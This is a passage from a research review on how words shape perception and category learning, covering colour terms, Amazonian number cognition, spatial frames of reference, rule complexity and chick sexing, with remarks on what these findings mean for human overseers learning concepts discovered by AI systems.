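A much larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination*, Vanek, Hilton and colleagues (2025) asked 3,912 native speakers of 80 languages to choose which of two blue tiles completed a grid. Sixteen of the languages have separate words for lighter and darker blue, but their speakers were neither significantly faster nor more accurate than the rest. Other tasks have given more positive results. For example, Greek also has two words for blue, and its speakers are better at noticing a briefly flashed target when it contrasts light blue with dark blue than when it contrasts two greens. German speakers do about equally well with both. If having two words for blue does help people see the difference, the benefit is small and depends on the task.

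Aubrey Gilbert, Terry Regier, Kay and Richard Ivry (2006) looked for the influence of words in one half of the brain. Whatever a person sees to the right of where they are looking goes first to the left half, which handles most language processing in most people. English speakers saw a ring of twelve squares and indicated which side the odd one was on. They found a green square among blue ones faster than a green square among slightly different greens, but only when the odd square was on the right, and verbal interference removed this advantage. Martinovic and colleagues list four later papers, one of them co-written by Kay, that did not reproduce the difference between the two sides.

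Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025), in *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, used a similar ring with 43 Himba from remote villages in Namibia and also found no difference between the sides, though they did not control eye movements. Their results are also relevant to whether people can acquire a missing category. In 2004 the Himba used one word for green and blue, and in a memory task they had no advantage at the boundary between the two colours. They have since had more contact with towns and picked up a separate word for green, *grine*, probably from the neighbouring Herero. Himba and British people now both find an odd square about a tenth of a second faster when it is green among blues, or blue among greens, than when all the squares have the same name. The new word may have caused the Himba's advantage, but this is uncertain because the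 earlier experiment used a different task.

Adults can therefore learn a colour category that their language lacks. The Dani learned to name new colours within days, and the Himba took up a new distinction in less than a generation. Once people have learned a category, they may no longer need the word for it. Wakui and colleagues describe a patient with brain damage who had lost almost all ability to name or sort colours but still chose the odd one out of a set by its colour category.

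### Why colour vocabularies differ

Languages can have very different colour words even if their speakers see colours the same way. Noga Zaslavsky, Charles Kemp, Regier and Naftali Tishby (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, treat a colour vocabulary as a compromise between precision and effort. A larger vocabulary lets a speaker tell a listener more precisely which colour is meant, but it takes more work to learn and use.

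In their model, a speaker wants to convey a colour, *U*. The speaker's impression of it, *M*, is slightly blurred, so it is a spread of probabilities over neighbouring colours. The speaker chooses a word, *W*, and the listener guesses the colour from the word. The best vocabulary is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*I(M;W) − β · I(W;U)*

The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, meaning how much information about the speaker's impression goes into the choice of word. The second contains its accuracy, meaning how much information the word gives the listener about the colour. Both are in bits, and β sets how much complexity a bit of accuracy is worth. The full expression for complexity is

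*I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]*

where the sum runs over all impressions and words, *p(m)* is how often speakers need to convey the impression *m*, *q(w|m)* is the chance that they choose the word *w* for it, and *q(w)* is how often they use that word overall. Suppose a language has four colour words, which people use equally often and always for the same colours. Then *q(w|m)* is 1 for the right word and 0 for the others, *q(w)* is ¼, and the complexity is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A language with a single colour word has a complexity of zero and tells the listener nothing. Since the speaker's impression is already blurred, accuracy can never exceed complexity, so having more than one word pays only if β is greater than 1.

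Each value of β has a best possible vocabulary, and together these form a curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that English and the 110 languages of the later survey all lie close to it. Shifting a language's categories round the colour wheel usually made them less efficient. As β rises, the best vocabulary gains categories in an order much like Berlin and Kay's. The calculation depends on an estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour, which the researchers derived partly from the naming data, so the fit is a little less impressive than it looks. Still, it explains how colour vocabularies can vary so much without being arbitrary, since speakers with the same eyes are solving the same problem but settle for different amounts of detail.

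### Number

People can see the difference between blue and green whether or not they have words for it. But nobody can see at a glance that a pile contains nineteen nuts, so number words might let people identify exact quantities that they can't recognize by sight.

People and many animals can recognise one, two or three things exactly without counting. They estimate larger quantities, and their errors grow in proportion to the quantity. Researchers measure the relative size of these errors by dividing the standard deviation of someone's answers by the average answer. A value of 0.15 means a person estimating ten objects will typically be off by one or two.

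Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú in Brazil. Mundurukú has words only for the numbers up to five, and speakers use most of them loosely. For instance, they said "one hand" for anything from five to nine dots. They did well when an estimate was enough. Even the youngest children could pick the larger of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots about 70 per cent of the time, and the Mundurukú matched ten French speakers at approximate addition of large quantities. Exact subtraction was much harder for them. They watched some dots go into a can and some come out, and then chose whether none, one or two remained. The Mundurukú did worse as the starting number rose, especially beyond four or five, while the French speakers' performance changed little. The answer was always small enough to name in Mundurukú,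 so the difficulty was in keeping track of the larger starting number.

The Pirahã, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, provide the most disputed case. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon gave seven Pirahã adults eight tasks. In the simplest, he laid out a row of batteries and each participant tried to match the number. They were accurate up to two or three and right about three-quarters of the time with larger rows. In harder tasks, their accuracy with large sets fell much further, sometimes to zero. Their errors fitted the pattern of people estimating, with a value of about 0.15 on the measure above, which suggests that they understood roughly what Gordon wanted. Gordon described the results as a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism, another name for the strong form of linguistic relativity.

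In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) first tested what Pirahã words for quantities mean. When they put out spools of thread one at a time, Pirahã speakers called one spool *hói*, which earlier researchers had translated as "one". When they started with ten spools and took them away, people began saying *hói* when six were left. The word apparently means something like "few", and the researchers found no Pirahã word for exactly one.

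Frank and colleagues then tested whether the difficulty lay in matching a quantity or in remembering it. Fourteen Pirahã adults put out balloons to match a row of spools. With the spools in front of them, they were right in 54 of 56 trials. When an experimenter hid the spools before they answered, they were right in only 24 of 56. They also scored 24 of 56 when the spools stayed in view but the row stretched away from them, so that they could not put a balloon beside each spool. When the spools went one by one into an opaque cup, nine of the adults were right in 12 of 36 trials. Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand that two sets can match exactly, and that one extra balloon means they no longer match, but lack a way of keeping track of an exact quantity from one place or moment to another. In this view, number words are a tool for doing that, a little like writing.

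Researchers still disagree about the simplest task. In *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, Caleb Everett (2013) reports a repeat with fourteen other Pirahã adults, who scored 24 of 56 on both the hidden row and the row stretching away, as before. But they were right in only 32 of 56 trials with the spools directly in front of them. Everett and the linguist Keren Madora suggested that the people in the 2008 experiment had benefited from earlier counting lessons. The MIT laboratory behind that experiment replies, on its page *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, that none of those people knew any counting words and that all of them estimated in the memory tasks. It adds that anyone who fails may have thought a rough match was good enough. This objection is fair, and it makes success more informative than failure here. At least some people with no number words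 can match large sets exactly.

The memory result is better supported, partly because experimenters can produce a similar effect in people who have number words. According to the same MIT page, English speakers behave somewhat like the Pirahã in these tasks when something else occupies their verbal resources. They still know what seven is, but they can't use the word to remember it.

The Pirahã differ from English speakers in much more than vocabulary, since they use no money and have little use for exact quantities. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) therefore studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their own gestures, known as homesign. They handled money and lived among people who counted. They held up fingers to tell others about quantities, but above three the number was often wrong, though usually close. They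 also made errors when matching sets of more than three objects, so living in a society that counts was evidently not enough for them to represent larger numbers exactly.

The language of the Tsimane' of Bolivia has number words up to a hundred, but adults differ in how far they can count, which allows a comparison within a single people. Benjamin Pitt, Edward Gibson and Steven Piantadosi (2022) gave 30 Tsimane' adults a matching task and estimated where each person switched from exact answers to estimates. Nobody's switching point was reliably above the highest number they could count to. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as showing that people who could count to about 20 did well in simple matching tasks, but in harder ones began estimating above their own counting limit. People who count further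 may also have had more schooling, but schooling alone would not explain why each person's accuracy changes near the last number word they know.

Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested twelve speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language. An earlier description had credited it with only five or ten number words, but the researchers found twenty, which shows how easily outsiders can underestimate a vocabulary. The Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve Portuguese speakers in non-verbal tasks with quantities up to twenty. The samples were small, and the tasks included no quantities above twenty, so the experiment cannot show how Awetý speakers handle quantities they have no words for.

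Counting words are one tool for handling exact numbers, and spatial arrangement is another. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes Australian children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne on exact number tasks. They relied on the spatial arrangement of the objects, which the Melbourne children rarely did.

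Attempts to teach exact number have had mixed results. The linguist Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that Pirahã adults asked for lessons and attended them for eight months, but none learned to count to ten. Other adults have succeeded. Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas (2011) tested 30 deaf Nicaraguans who varied in how well they could count, and concluded that people who live among counters can learn to track exact quantities in adulthood, provided they memorise a sequence of number symbols. According to the MIT page, Tsimane' children go through the same stages as children in industrialised countries, but learn to count at about eight instead of three or four. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes Amazonian communities that needed numbers for trade and borrowed Spanish numerals or coined their own expressions. Learners who succeed reach the level of use, since they can apply the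 numbers to new collections, but they take far longer than they would to learn a colour name.

### Space

English speakers usually describe the positions of nearby objects from their own point of view, saying, for example, that the cup is to the left of the plate. Speakers of the Mayan language Tzeltal in Tenejapa, in southern Mexico, rarely do this. Their land slopes down towards the north, and they may say that the cup is downhill of the plate even when both are on a level table. Linguists call the first system an egocentric frame of reference, because its directions are based on the viewer's body, and the second a geocentric frame, because its directions are based on the surroundings.

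In the 1990s Stephen Levinson, Penelope Brown and their colleagues devised a test of which frame people use when they are not speaking. A person memorises a row of toy animals that face right, which is also north, then turns round to a second table and rebuilds the row. Someone who remembered "right" will make the animals face right, which is now south, while someone who remembered "north" will make them face left. Dutch speakers nearly always preserved left and right, and most Tenejapans preserved the geographical direction. The researchers found a similar match between language and memory in many other communities.

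Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman (2002) thought the surroundings might explain the difference, because Tenejapans had done the task outdoors and Dutch speakers indoors. They gave the task to American students, who mostly preserved left and right when the blinds were down but gave more mixed answers when they could see outside. A toy duck pond on each table could lead the students to either solution. Li and Gleitman argued that everyone has both frames and chooses between them depending on the circumstances.

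Levinson, Sotaro Kita, Daniel Haun and Björn Rasch replied in the same year that Dutch speakers still preserved left and right when they did the task outdoors. They also argued that the students could have solved the task a third way, by remembering that the animals were facing the duck pond. Unlike a half turn, a quarter turn can distinguish this from remembering north, and in their own experiments people followed the landmark rather than the compass direction.

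The rotation task has no wrong answer, so it measures preference rather than ability. Li, Linda Abarbanell, Gleitman and Anna Papafragou (2011) gave Tenejapans problems with only one right answer. In some, the answer kept its position relative to the person's body as they turned, and in others it stayed fixed relative to the surroundings. The Tenejapans solved the first kind at least as well as the second, though they rarely describe where objects are relative to their bodies. Haun and colleagues (2011) got a less encouraging result when they told Dutch and Namibian schoolchildren to rebuild arrangements using the frame they did not normally use. The children could not switch easily and did worse when they tried. The two results are compatible if people have both frames but need practice to use the unfamiliar one for a complicated arrangement.

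Shusterman and Li (2016) taught new direction words to English-speaking four-year-olds. The children readily learned words that meant something like north and south and applied them in new situations. They found left and right harder, but learned them when the teacher first applied the words to the child's own body. People can begin using an unfamiliar frame of reference within a session or so, although using it as fluently as a Tenejapan adult presumably takes years.

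People in a single community can also use more than one spatial frame of reference. Pitt and colleagues (2022) found that Tsimane' adults tended to remember left-right positions relative to their surroundings and front-back positions relative to their own bodies. The same people switched frames depending on the direction, which is hard to explain if their language had given them only one.

### What carries over to machines

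These results give little reason to worry about overseers who merely lack a word for a machine's concept. Speakers without two words for blue can see both blues, and Tenejapans can solve problems about left and right. The number experiments are more worrying. An overseer might see that two of a system's decisions belong together when looking at them side by side, but lose track of the grouping over a month of reviewing hundreds of cases, much as the Pirahã lost track of the number of spools in a row once it was out of sight. Naming the grouping might not be enough. "Seven" is useful because it belongs to a memorised sequence and people know a procedure for applying it, so overseers may need a notation and a routine as well as a word.

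We can learn much less from these studies about minds that differ in more than vocabulary, because all the speakers have human brains, senses and memory limits. Zaslavsky and colleagues could put 111 languages on one graph because they assumed that all the speakers perceive colour in the same way. A machine may respond to inputs that people cannot perceive, and it may be able to handle far more complexity. Suppose a system sorts its cases into 4,096 equally common groups, which takes 12 bits. An overseer who can manage only 16 equally common categories has 4 bits, so each category would combine 256 of the machine's groups on average. That might be harmless, or it might put safe and dangerous cases under the same name, and someone would have to measure what the categories leave out to find out which.

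The experimenters also had an advantage that overseers will often lack, because they could count the spools themselves and so knew when a Pirahã speaker was wrong. Even so, they argued for years about whether people had understood the task. If only the AI system can identify which cases fall under its concept, an overseer will find it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the teaching, the learner or a mistaken concept.

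Comparisons between species bear more directly on whether a learner can acquire a concept at all. Frank and colleagues note that human adults routinely handle exact numbers in ways that other animals cannot, even after extensive training. A person who has never learned to count and an animal might both fail to track how many nuts are in a can, and a single test would not show that only the person could learn to do it. Some deaf Nicaraguans did learn to track exact quantities as adults. Experiments with only human learners cannot show whether people could learn a machine's concepts, as those Nicaraguans learned exact quantities, or would fail even with extensive training, as the animals did.

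## Experiments on how people learn new categories, with and without words

Speakers of different languages differ in much more than vocabulary, so comparing them cannot clearly isolate the effect of lacking a word. Psychologists can avoid this problem by inventing a category, teaching it to people who share a language, and giving only some of them a name for it. They can also vary the category to find out what makes some categories easier to learn than others.

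### Naming the category

Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2007. American students imagined that they were exploring a planet with two sorts of alien, one to approach and one to avoid. The two sorts looked similar, but one had a flatter base and a subtle ridge on its head. Sixteen aliens appeared one at a time, the student pressed a key to move towards or away from each, and a bell or a buzz showed whether that was right. Some students then also saw a made-up word, "leebish" or "grecious", that went with that sort of alien. The word added no information, since the students already knew which sort they had just seen, but those who saw the words learned faster.

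A second experiment, with 75 students, tested whether any extra cue would have the same effect. Some students read the words, some heard them, some watched each alien move up or down to the side of the planet where it "lived", and some got nothing extra. Students who read or heard the words learned faster than the other two groups. The movement didn't help, even though it was as reliable a cue as the words.

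Later experiments have given this result mixed support. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults, and those who were given words improved no faster than the rest. People who heard the words scored about nine percentage points higher than people who read them. However, the analysis treated each person's nine rounds of trials as independent, and each group had only 19 people, so the gap may be due to chance. The online volunteers were also less accurate overall than the original students, which may have made any benefit from words harder to detect.

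In *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*, Mertens, Colunga and Kim taught 41 students to sort one-eyed aliens into two kinds by the tilt of the stripes in the eye. Students who were given names for the kinds learned faster, but the effect was modest, and the two groups did not differ reliably in any one round or in overall accuracy. The researchers had chosen tilt because names gave no advantage in their earlier work, where the kinds differed in stripe width. They also asked the students whether two briefly shown aliens were identical. Students who had learned names noticed 80 per cent of differences in tilt between aliens of different kinds and 76 per cent of equally large differences between aliens of the same kind. For the other students, both figures were 79 per cent. Scott, Foley and Bozic (2025), in *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual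 categorisation and discrimination*, also report a benefit from names for new alien species.

Names can also slow learning. In 2011 Chandra Brojde, Chelsea Porter and Eliana Colunga found this when people had to sort objects by texture or brightness. English names for objects mostly go by shape, so a new name probably led people to look at shape. Hofer, in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, describes a computer model that reproduces both results. The model uses a name to make assumptions about the kind of category, which speed up learning if they are right and slow it down if they are wrong. This is a reason to be careful when coining words for a machine's concepts, because a network need not group things the way English nouns do.

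### Naming the features

Having a name for a whole category seems to help people learn it a little, some of the time, but having names for the features that define it helps more. In *Finding categories through words* (2020), Zettersten and Lupyan had people sort circles divided into three coloured segments. The colour of one segment always showed which box was correct, so a rule such as "blue goes in box A" was enough. Half the people saw colours that English speakers name easily, such as blue and orange. The others saw colours that are harder to name, such as a dull mustard and a pinkish grey.

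To measure how easy a colour is to name, Zettersten and Lupyan used an online survey in which about 135,000 people had named colours. If *N* people name a colour, and *n₁* of them give one name, *n₂* another and so on, the score is

*D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)*

This is the chance that two of those people, picked at random, used the same name. If six people out of ten say "red" and four say "pink", the score is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.47. If the other four each use a different name, it falls to 0.33. In the survey, the orange scored 0.73 and the pinkish grey scored 0.05.

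After 24 trials, people with easily named colours had averaged 84 per cent correct and those with hard-to-name colours 68 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In this experiment and a close repeat of it, 18 of the 100 participants were still doing badly in the final round, and 16 of those had the hard-to-name colours.

Colours with common names also tend to be more vivid, and might be easier to tell apart. Zettersten and Lupyan therefore timed other volunteers telling the colours apart and chose a new set in which the hard-to-name colours were just as easy to distinguish. Accuracy was still higher with the easy-to-name colours, at 78 per cent against 66. In their strictest test, the features were silhouettes made from tangram pieces, which looked like a duck or a camel when upright. Half of the 119 participants saw the same silhouettes rotated, which made them harder to recognise. Rotating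 a shape doesn't make it more complex, but accuracy was 64 per cent with the rotated shapes and 72 per cent with the upright ones. This gap was smaller than the one for colours, and it was no longer reliable when the analysis left out people who had failed to learn.

Zettersten and Lupyan think that people learn such categories by guessing rules, and that a short name makes a guess easier to form and test. "It's the red ones" comes to mind more readily than "it's the ones with that sort of pinkish purple". Zettersten (2023) reports the same effect in children, about half as large as in adults. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with the difficult colours.

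All this evidence relies on names that people have known for years, and easily named things may also be more familiar in other ways. Teaching the names during the experiment is a more direct test. A 2014 experiment found that newly taught names for shapes helped people use the shapes, but *No Effect of Verbal Labels for the Shapes on Type II Categorization* describes a failure to reproduce this with a different sorting task, even after two days of training. Overseers given a glossary of new terms may likewise be unable to think with them after two days.

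### The length of the rule

Some categories are hard to learn even when every feature has a familiar name. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people learn to sort eight objects into two groups of four. Each object was square or triangular, black or white, and large or small. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects, but these reduce to six types of problem if the three features are treated as interchangeable.

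Shepard and colleagues tested only six people. *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated the experiment with 120 students and found the same order of difficulty. A group defined by one feature (Type I) was easiest, and a group with no rule simpler than a list of its members (Type VI) was hardest. More surprisingly, people found Type II, an exclusive-or rule, easier than Types III, IV and V.

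Writing out the first two types shows how they differ. Let *s* mean square, *b* black and *l* large, with a dash for "not", so that *s′* is a triangle. Letters side by side mean "and", while a plus sign means "or". If the group is the four squares, a full list of its members is

*sbl + sbl′ + sb′l + sb′l′*

which uses twelve letters. Every member is a square, and every combination of colour and size appears, so the list shortens to *s(b + b′)(l + l′)*. Everything is either black or not black, and either large or not large, so both brackets can go. That leaves *s*, a rule one letter long.

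Now suppose the group is the black squares and the white triangles:

*sbl + sbl′ + s′b′l + s′b′l′*

Size drops out as before, which leaves *sb + s′b′*. None of the remaining four letters can be removed. Half of the squares are in the group, as are half of the triangles, half of the black things and half of the white things. A learner who checks only the shape, or only the colour, will therefore do no better than chance, while one who checks both can classify every object correctly.

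*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) proposed that the length of the shortest such formula determines how hard a category is to learn. The study tested 41 types of category with three or four features, using drawings of amoebas. People studied all the examples and non-examples on one screen for a few seconds, then said which amoebas belonged to the species. They made more mistakes as the formulas got longer, and did better when there were fewer examples than non-examples. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in the results.

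Finding the shortest formula is hard even for a computer, and Feldman used approximate methods. In 2006 Ronaldo Vigo pointed out that some of the formulas could be shorter. Feldman's formula for Type III has six letters, but *sl + bl′* ("large squares and small black things") describes the same group in four. The table gives both counts, along with the average error rates that Nosofsky and colleagues found.

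| Type | Example of a group | Length according to Feldman | Shortest length | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 | 4 | 3.2% |
| III | Large squares and small black things | 6 | 4 | 6.1% |
| IV | Anything that is at least two of square, black and large | 6 | 5 | 6.5% |
| V | Squares, but with the small white triangle in place of the small white square | 6 | 6 | 7.5% |
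| VI | Anything that is exactly one, or all three, of square, black and large | 10 | 10 | 14.3% |

On the corrected count, Types II and III have equally long descriptions, yet people made about twice as many errors with Type III, so length predicts difficulty only roughly. Shepard and colleagues had suggested that attention also matters, because people learning Type II can stop paying attention to size, while those learning Type III have to keep track of all three features. Nosofsky and colleagues support this explanation. Ignoring a feature only helps if people can attend to the features separately. With patches of colour that vary in brightness and saturation, which most people see as a single impression, Type II becomes harder than Types III to V.

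The length of a rule also depends on the vocabulary available for writing it. Suppose someone sorts pairs of socks, each of which is black or white. Using only *and*, *or* and *not*, a good pair is "left black and right black, or left white and right white", which is as long as an exclusive-or. In English it is a pair that matches. Type VI also has a short rule for anyone who can count, because its members have an odd number of the three features. With thirty features that rule would be just as short, but the formula would have to mention features at least nine hundred times. Zettersten and Lupyan make a related point about the letters T and L. A person who can't read has to consider where two lines meet, while a reader just sees a T. Some machine concepts that look hopelessly complicated may be short in terms of an idea that people could learn first, but we can't tell from a long description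 whether such an idea exists.

### Categories that people learn but cannot describe

The psychologists F. Gregory Ashby and W. Todd Maddox have studied *information-integration* categories, in which a learner has to combine two or more features in a way that is hard to put into words. Their typical stimulus is a disc filled with stripes, whose width and tilt vary from disc to disc. For example, a disc might belong to group A if its tilt in degrees is more than ten times its stripe width in millimetres, and to group B otherwise. A disc with stripes tilted at 50 degrees would then be in group A if the stripes were 4 millimetres wide and in group B if they were 6. This rule is easy to write as a formula, but people can't measure degrees and millimetres by eye, and "more tilted than wide" has no clear meaning.

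People can nevertheless learn such categories over several hundred trials if they find out after each one whether they were right. They score higher than they could with any rule based on width or tilt alone. When asked how they did it, they often say they went by feel, or describe a simple rule that could not have produced their score.

Ashby and colleagues explain this with two learning systems. One tests rules that a person could state, and needs attention and working memory, which holds the few things someone is thinking about at the moment. The other gradually connects what a person sees with a response, and needs a chemical reward signal soon after the response. Their evidence is that some changes to the task harm one kind of learning but not the other. In 2003 Maddox, Ashby and Corey Bohil found that delaying feedback by a few seconds hurt learning of information-integration categories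 but not of rule-based ones. *Within-category discontinuity interacts with verbal rule complexity in perceptual category learning* (2007) reports that a more complicated verbal rule made rule-based categories harder to learn, but not information-integration categories.

Critics reply that the two tasks also differ in difficulty. The rule usually involves one feature and the information-integration category always involves at least two, so a change might harm one task more for that reason alone. Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish examined a 2006 experiment in which doing a memory task at the same time had interfered mainly with rule-based learning. In 2010 they reported three new versions, and a single system could explain the results of all three. The original difference also disappeared when they included only people who had learned the categories and done the memory task properly.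 In 2012 they found that the effect of delayed feedback depended on what people looked at while they waited.

In the model that best fitted the data of Nosofsky and colleagues, people store individual examples, compare each new object with them, and learn which features to attend to. A model like this can learn categories with or without a rule that can be put into words, so one learning system might be enough to explain both. Both sides of the dispute over mechanisms accept that feedback can teach people to recognise members of a category they would struggle to define, and this matters more for overseers than which mechanism is right.

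Rules may not depend on language either. Smith, Minda and Washburn (2004), in *Category Learning in Rhesus Monkeys*, recall that Shepard and colleagues thought words might help people find rules. But in later experiments with striped discs, macaques and capuchin monkeys, like people, learned a one-feature category faster than an otherwise identical information-integration one. Pigeons and rats learned both equally well. Monkeys have no words, so something else must let them pick out a single feature and ignore the rest.

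### Sexing chicks

A skill may be describable even if the people who have it can't describe it. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks on the day they hatch, when they look almost identical. Professional sexers squeeze open the vent under the tail and look inside for less than half a second. They sort about a thousand chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. People in the trade believed this took years of practice, and philosophers have often used it as an example of knowledge that nobody can put into words.

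Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar studied chick sexing in 1987 with the help of a very experienced sexer. They showed 18 photographs of chicks' vents, including some rare and difficult ones, to people who had never done the job. These novices got 60.5 per cent right. They then read brief instructions that explained where to find one small structure and that it bulges in males but is flat or hollow in females. When they saw the photographs again in a different order, they got 84 per cent right. A group of professionals scored 72 per cent on the same photographs. The novices also tended to find the same photographs hard as the professionals did, but only after reading the instructions.

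The novices had learned only part of chick sexing. Someone else had opened the vent, held the chick still and taken a clear photograph, and the novices could look at it for much longer than half a second. The pictures were also difficult, which may explain why the professionals did so much worse than they do at work. Even so, a few sentences taught the novices most of what people had thought only long practice could teach about seeing the difference. No such sentences exist for the striped discs, but they worked here because the category turned out to be close to Type I. It had one decisive feature, and the hard part was knowing where to look.

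The case also suggests that experts are not always the best people to describe their own skill. Biederman studied how people recognise objects from simple contrasts of shape, so he could look for such a contrast in the photographs. Similarly, an outside investigator might be able to describe an AI system's concept well even if the system itself describes it poorly.

Describing something can make people worse at recognising it when the words don't capture what matters. In a 1990 experiment, people watched a film of a bank robbery, and those who then spent five minutes describing the robber's face were worse at picking him out of a set of photographs than those who had done something else. Brown (2014) calls this *verbal overshadowing*, a loss of memory for something non-verbal after a person has described it. An overseer who has learned to recognise a pattern by feel might therefore lose some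 accuracy by writing a hasty definition and then trusting it.

### How many variables people can relate at once

A rule can be put into words and still involve too much for a person to take in. Suppose a drug shortens an illness more in young patients than in old ones. Suppose also that this difference is greater in women than in men, but only at a high dose. To understand the second finding, a reader has to consider drug, age, sex and dose together, because leaving out any one changes the meaning of the others. Statisticians call this a four-way interaction.

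In 2005 Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain gave bar charts of such interactions to people who were used to interpreting data. The participants were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables is about the most that people can relate at once.

This was one task with one kind of chart, and some people might manage five variables with practice. But even a limit of five or six would be far below the number of values that a neural network can combine. The limit is less severe than it sounds because it applies only to variables that people have to consider together. A pilot can go through a checklist of forty items because each item can be checked independently of the others.

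People also get round the limit by *chunking*, which means treating several things as one. Someone who thinks of distance and time as speed handles one variable instead of two, which leaves room for another. But to see how distance and time affect each other, they have to consider them separately again. K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 on a student who could at first repeat about seven random digits. The student was a keen runner and began to remember groups of digits as race times, so that 3492 became a near-record time for the mile. After more than 230 hours of practice, the student could repeat 79 digits, but still only about six letters.

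The runner already knew many race times. An overseer who wants to chunk a machine's variables will need similar knowledge to make certain combinations meaningful, but such knowledge may not exist for some groupings.

People can also use a flow chart on paper. Anyone can follow one with five questions and reach the right box, even if they could never hold the whole chart in mind. But following the steps doesn't make them understand the whole, just as working through a language model's sums by hand doesn't make them understand the model. The chart is therefore more useful to an inspector who only has to sort cases than to one who has to judge whether the chart itself is sensible.

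Sometimes people can learn a difficult category once the task is changed. People find it very hard to learn categories defined by several relations between objects (one is larger, darker or higher than the other) when each member has most of the relations but no single relation is common to all. Jung and Hummel, in *Making Probabilistic Relational Categories Learnable*, found that many more people learned when asked which object in a picture was "winning" instead of which category the picture belonged to. One likely reason is that "winning" let people add each relation to a single running score instead of looking for a relation that every picture shared. If the researchers had asked only which category each picture belonged to, they might have concluded that most people could not learn the category.

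### Which levels of conveyance need words

People need words least at the levels of recognition and use. In the alien experiments, students who were given no names for the aliens still learned which ones to approach and which to avoid, and chick sexers made a living from a distinction that most of them could not explain. To point to a concept, people need an agreed sign, but a number would work as well as a name.

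What people learn without words may not carry over to unfamiliar cases. In 2012 Michael Casale, Jessica Roeder and Ashby trained people on one range of stimuli, then tested them on a new range where the same principle held. People who had learned a rule they could state applied it almost perfectly to the new stimuli. Those who had learned an information-integration category showed no sign that they could do the same. They had learned to recognise only cases fairly close to the ones they had practised on. An overseer trained by feedback on a system's ordinary decisions could have the same weakness, and would probably be least reliable in the unusual cases where oversight matters most.

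Words also help people agree on how to group things. Suffill and Lupyan had volunteers sort unfamiliar shapes by similarity. Those who had first seen each shape with one of two made-up names agreed more in their sorting than those who had seen the shapes without names. A team of overseers needs such agreement, because two people who each learned a category by feel can't easily discover that their categories differ slightly. The overseers may still be wrong, though, because a shared name can spread a mistaken grouping as easily as a correct one.

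Explanation is the level that depends most on words or another notation, such as a formula or a diagram. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices could say that a chick was male because a particular structure bulged, and anyone who doubted them could check. Someone who has learned to sort the striped discs by intuition can offer a critic only a record of past successes.

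## Experiments that taught experts concepts found by machines

Biederman and Shiffrar could teach chick sexing in a few sentences because an expert sexer helped them find the feature that mattered. With a neural network, researchers have to work out the feature from its activations or behaviour. At least three groups have done this and then tested people on new cases. One taught chess concepts to grandmasters, another taught eye doctors to tell men's retinas from women's, and the third taught pathologists a warning sign in colon cancer.

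### Familiar concepts in chess networks

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any chess position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who is likely to win. The search procedure uses these estimates to explore continuations, and AlphaZero plays the move that looks best.

Researchers looked for familiar concepts in AlphaZero before they looked for new ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) used probes, which are simple formulas that use a network's activations to predict something people can already measure. The probes predicted many human concepts accurately, although AlphaZero was never rewarded for playing like a person. Many of these concepts became predictable around the stage of training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

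In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They used probes, which are simple formulas for detecting a concept inside a network. In the early layers, or stages of computation, they could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues call these deeper representations "alien". However, a probe can also fail because the network stores a familiar concept in a form that a simple formula can't read. Even if the deeper concepts are unfamiliar, people might still be able to learn them.

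### Finding concepts that nobody has named

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that had no names, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. During a search, AlphaZero selects one line of play and rejects others. If a concept guided the choice, it should be more present along the chosen line than along a rejected one, or less present if the line was chosen to prevent something. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

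They represented a concept as a vector, *v*, which is a list with one number for each activation in a layer. To score a position, they multiplied each activation by the matching number in *v* and added up the results. If *z⁺ₜ* stands for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z⁻ₜ* for those after *t* moves of a rejected line, the task is to

*minimise ‖v‖₁ so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T*

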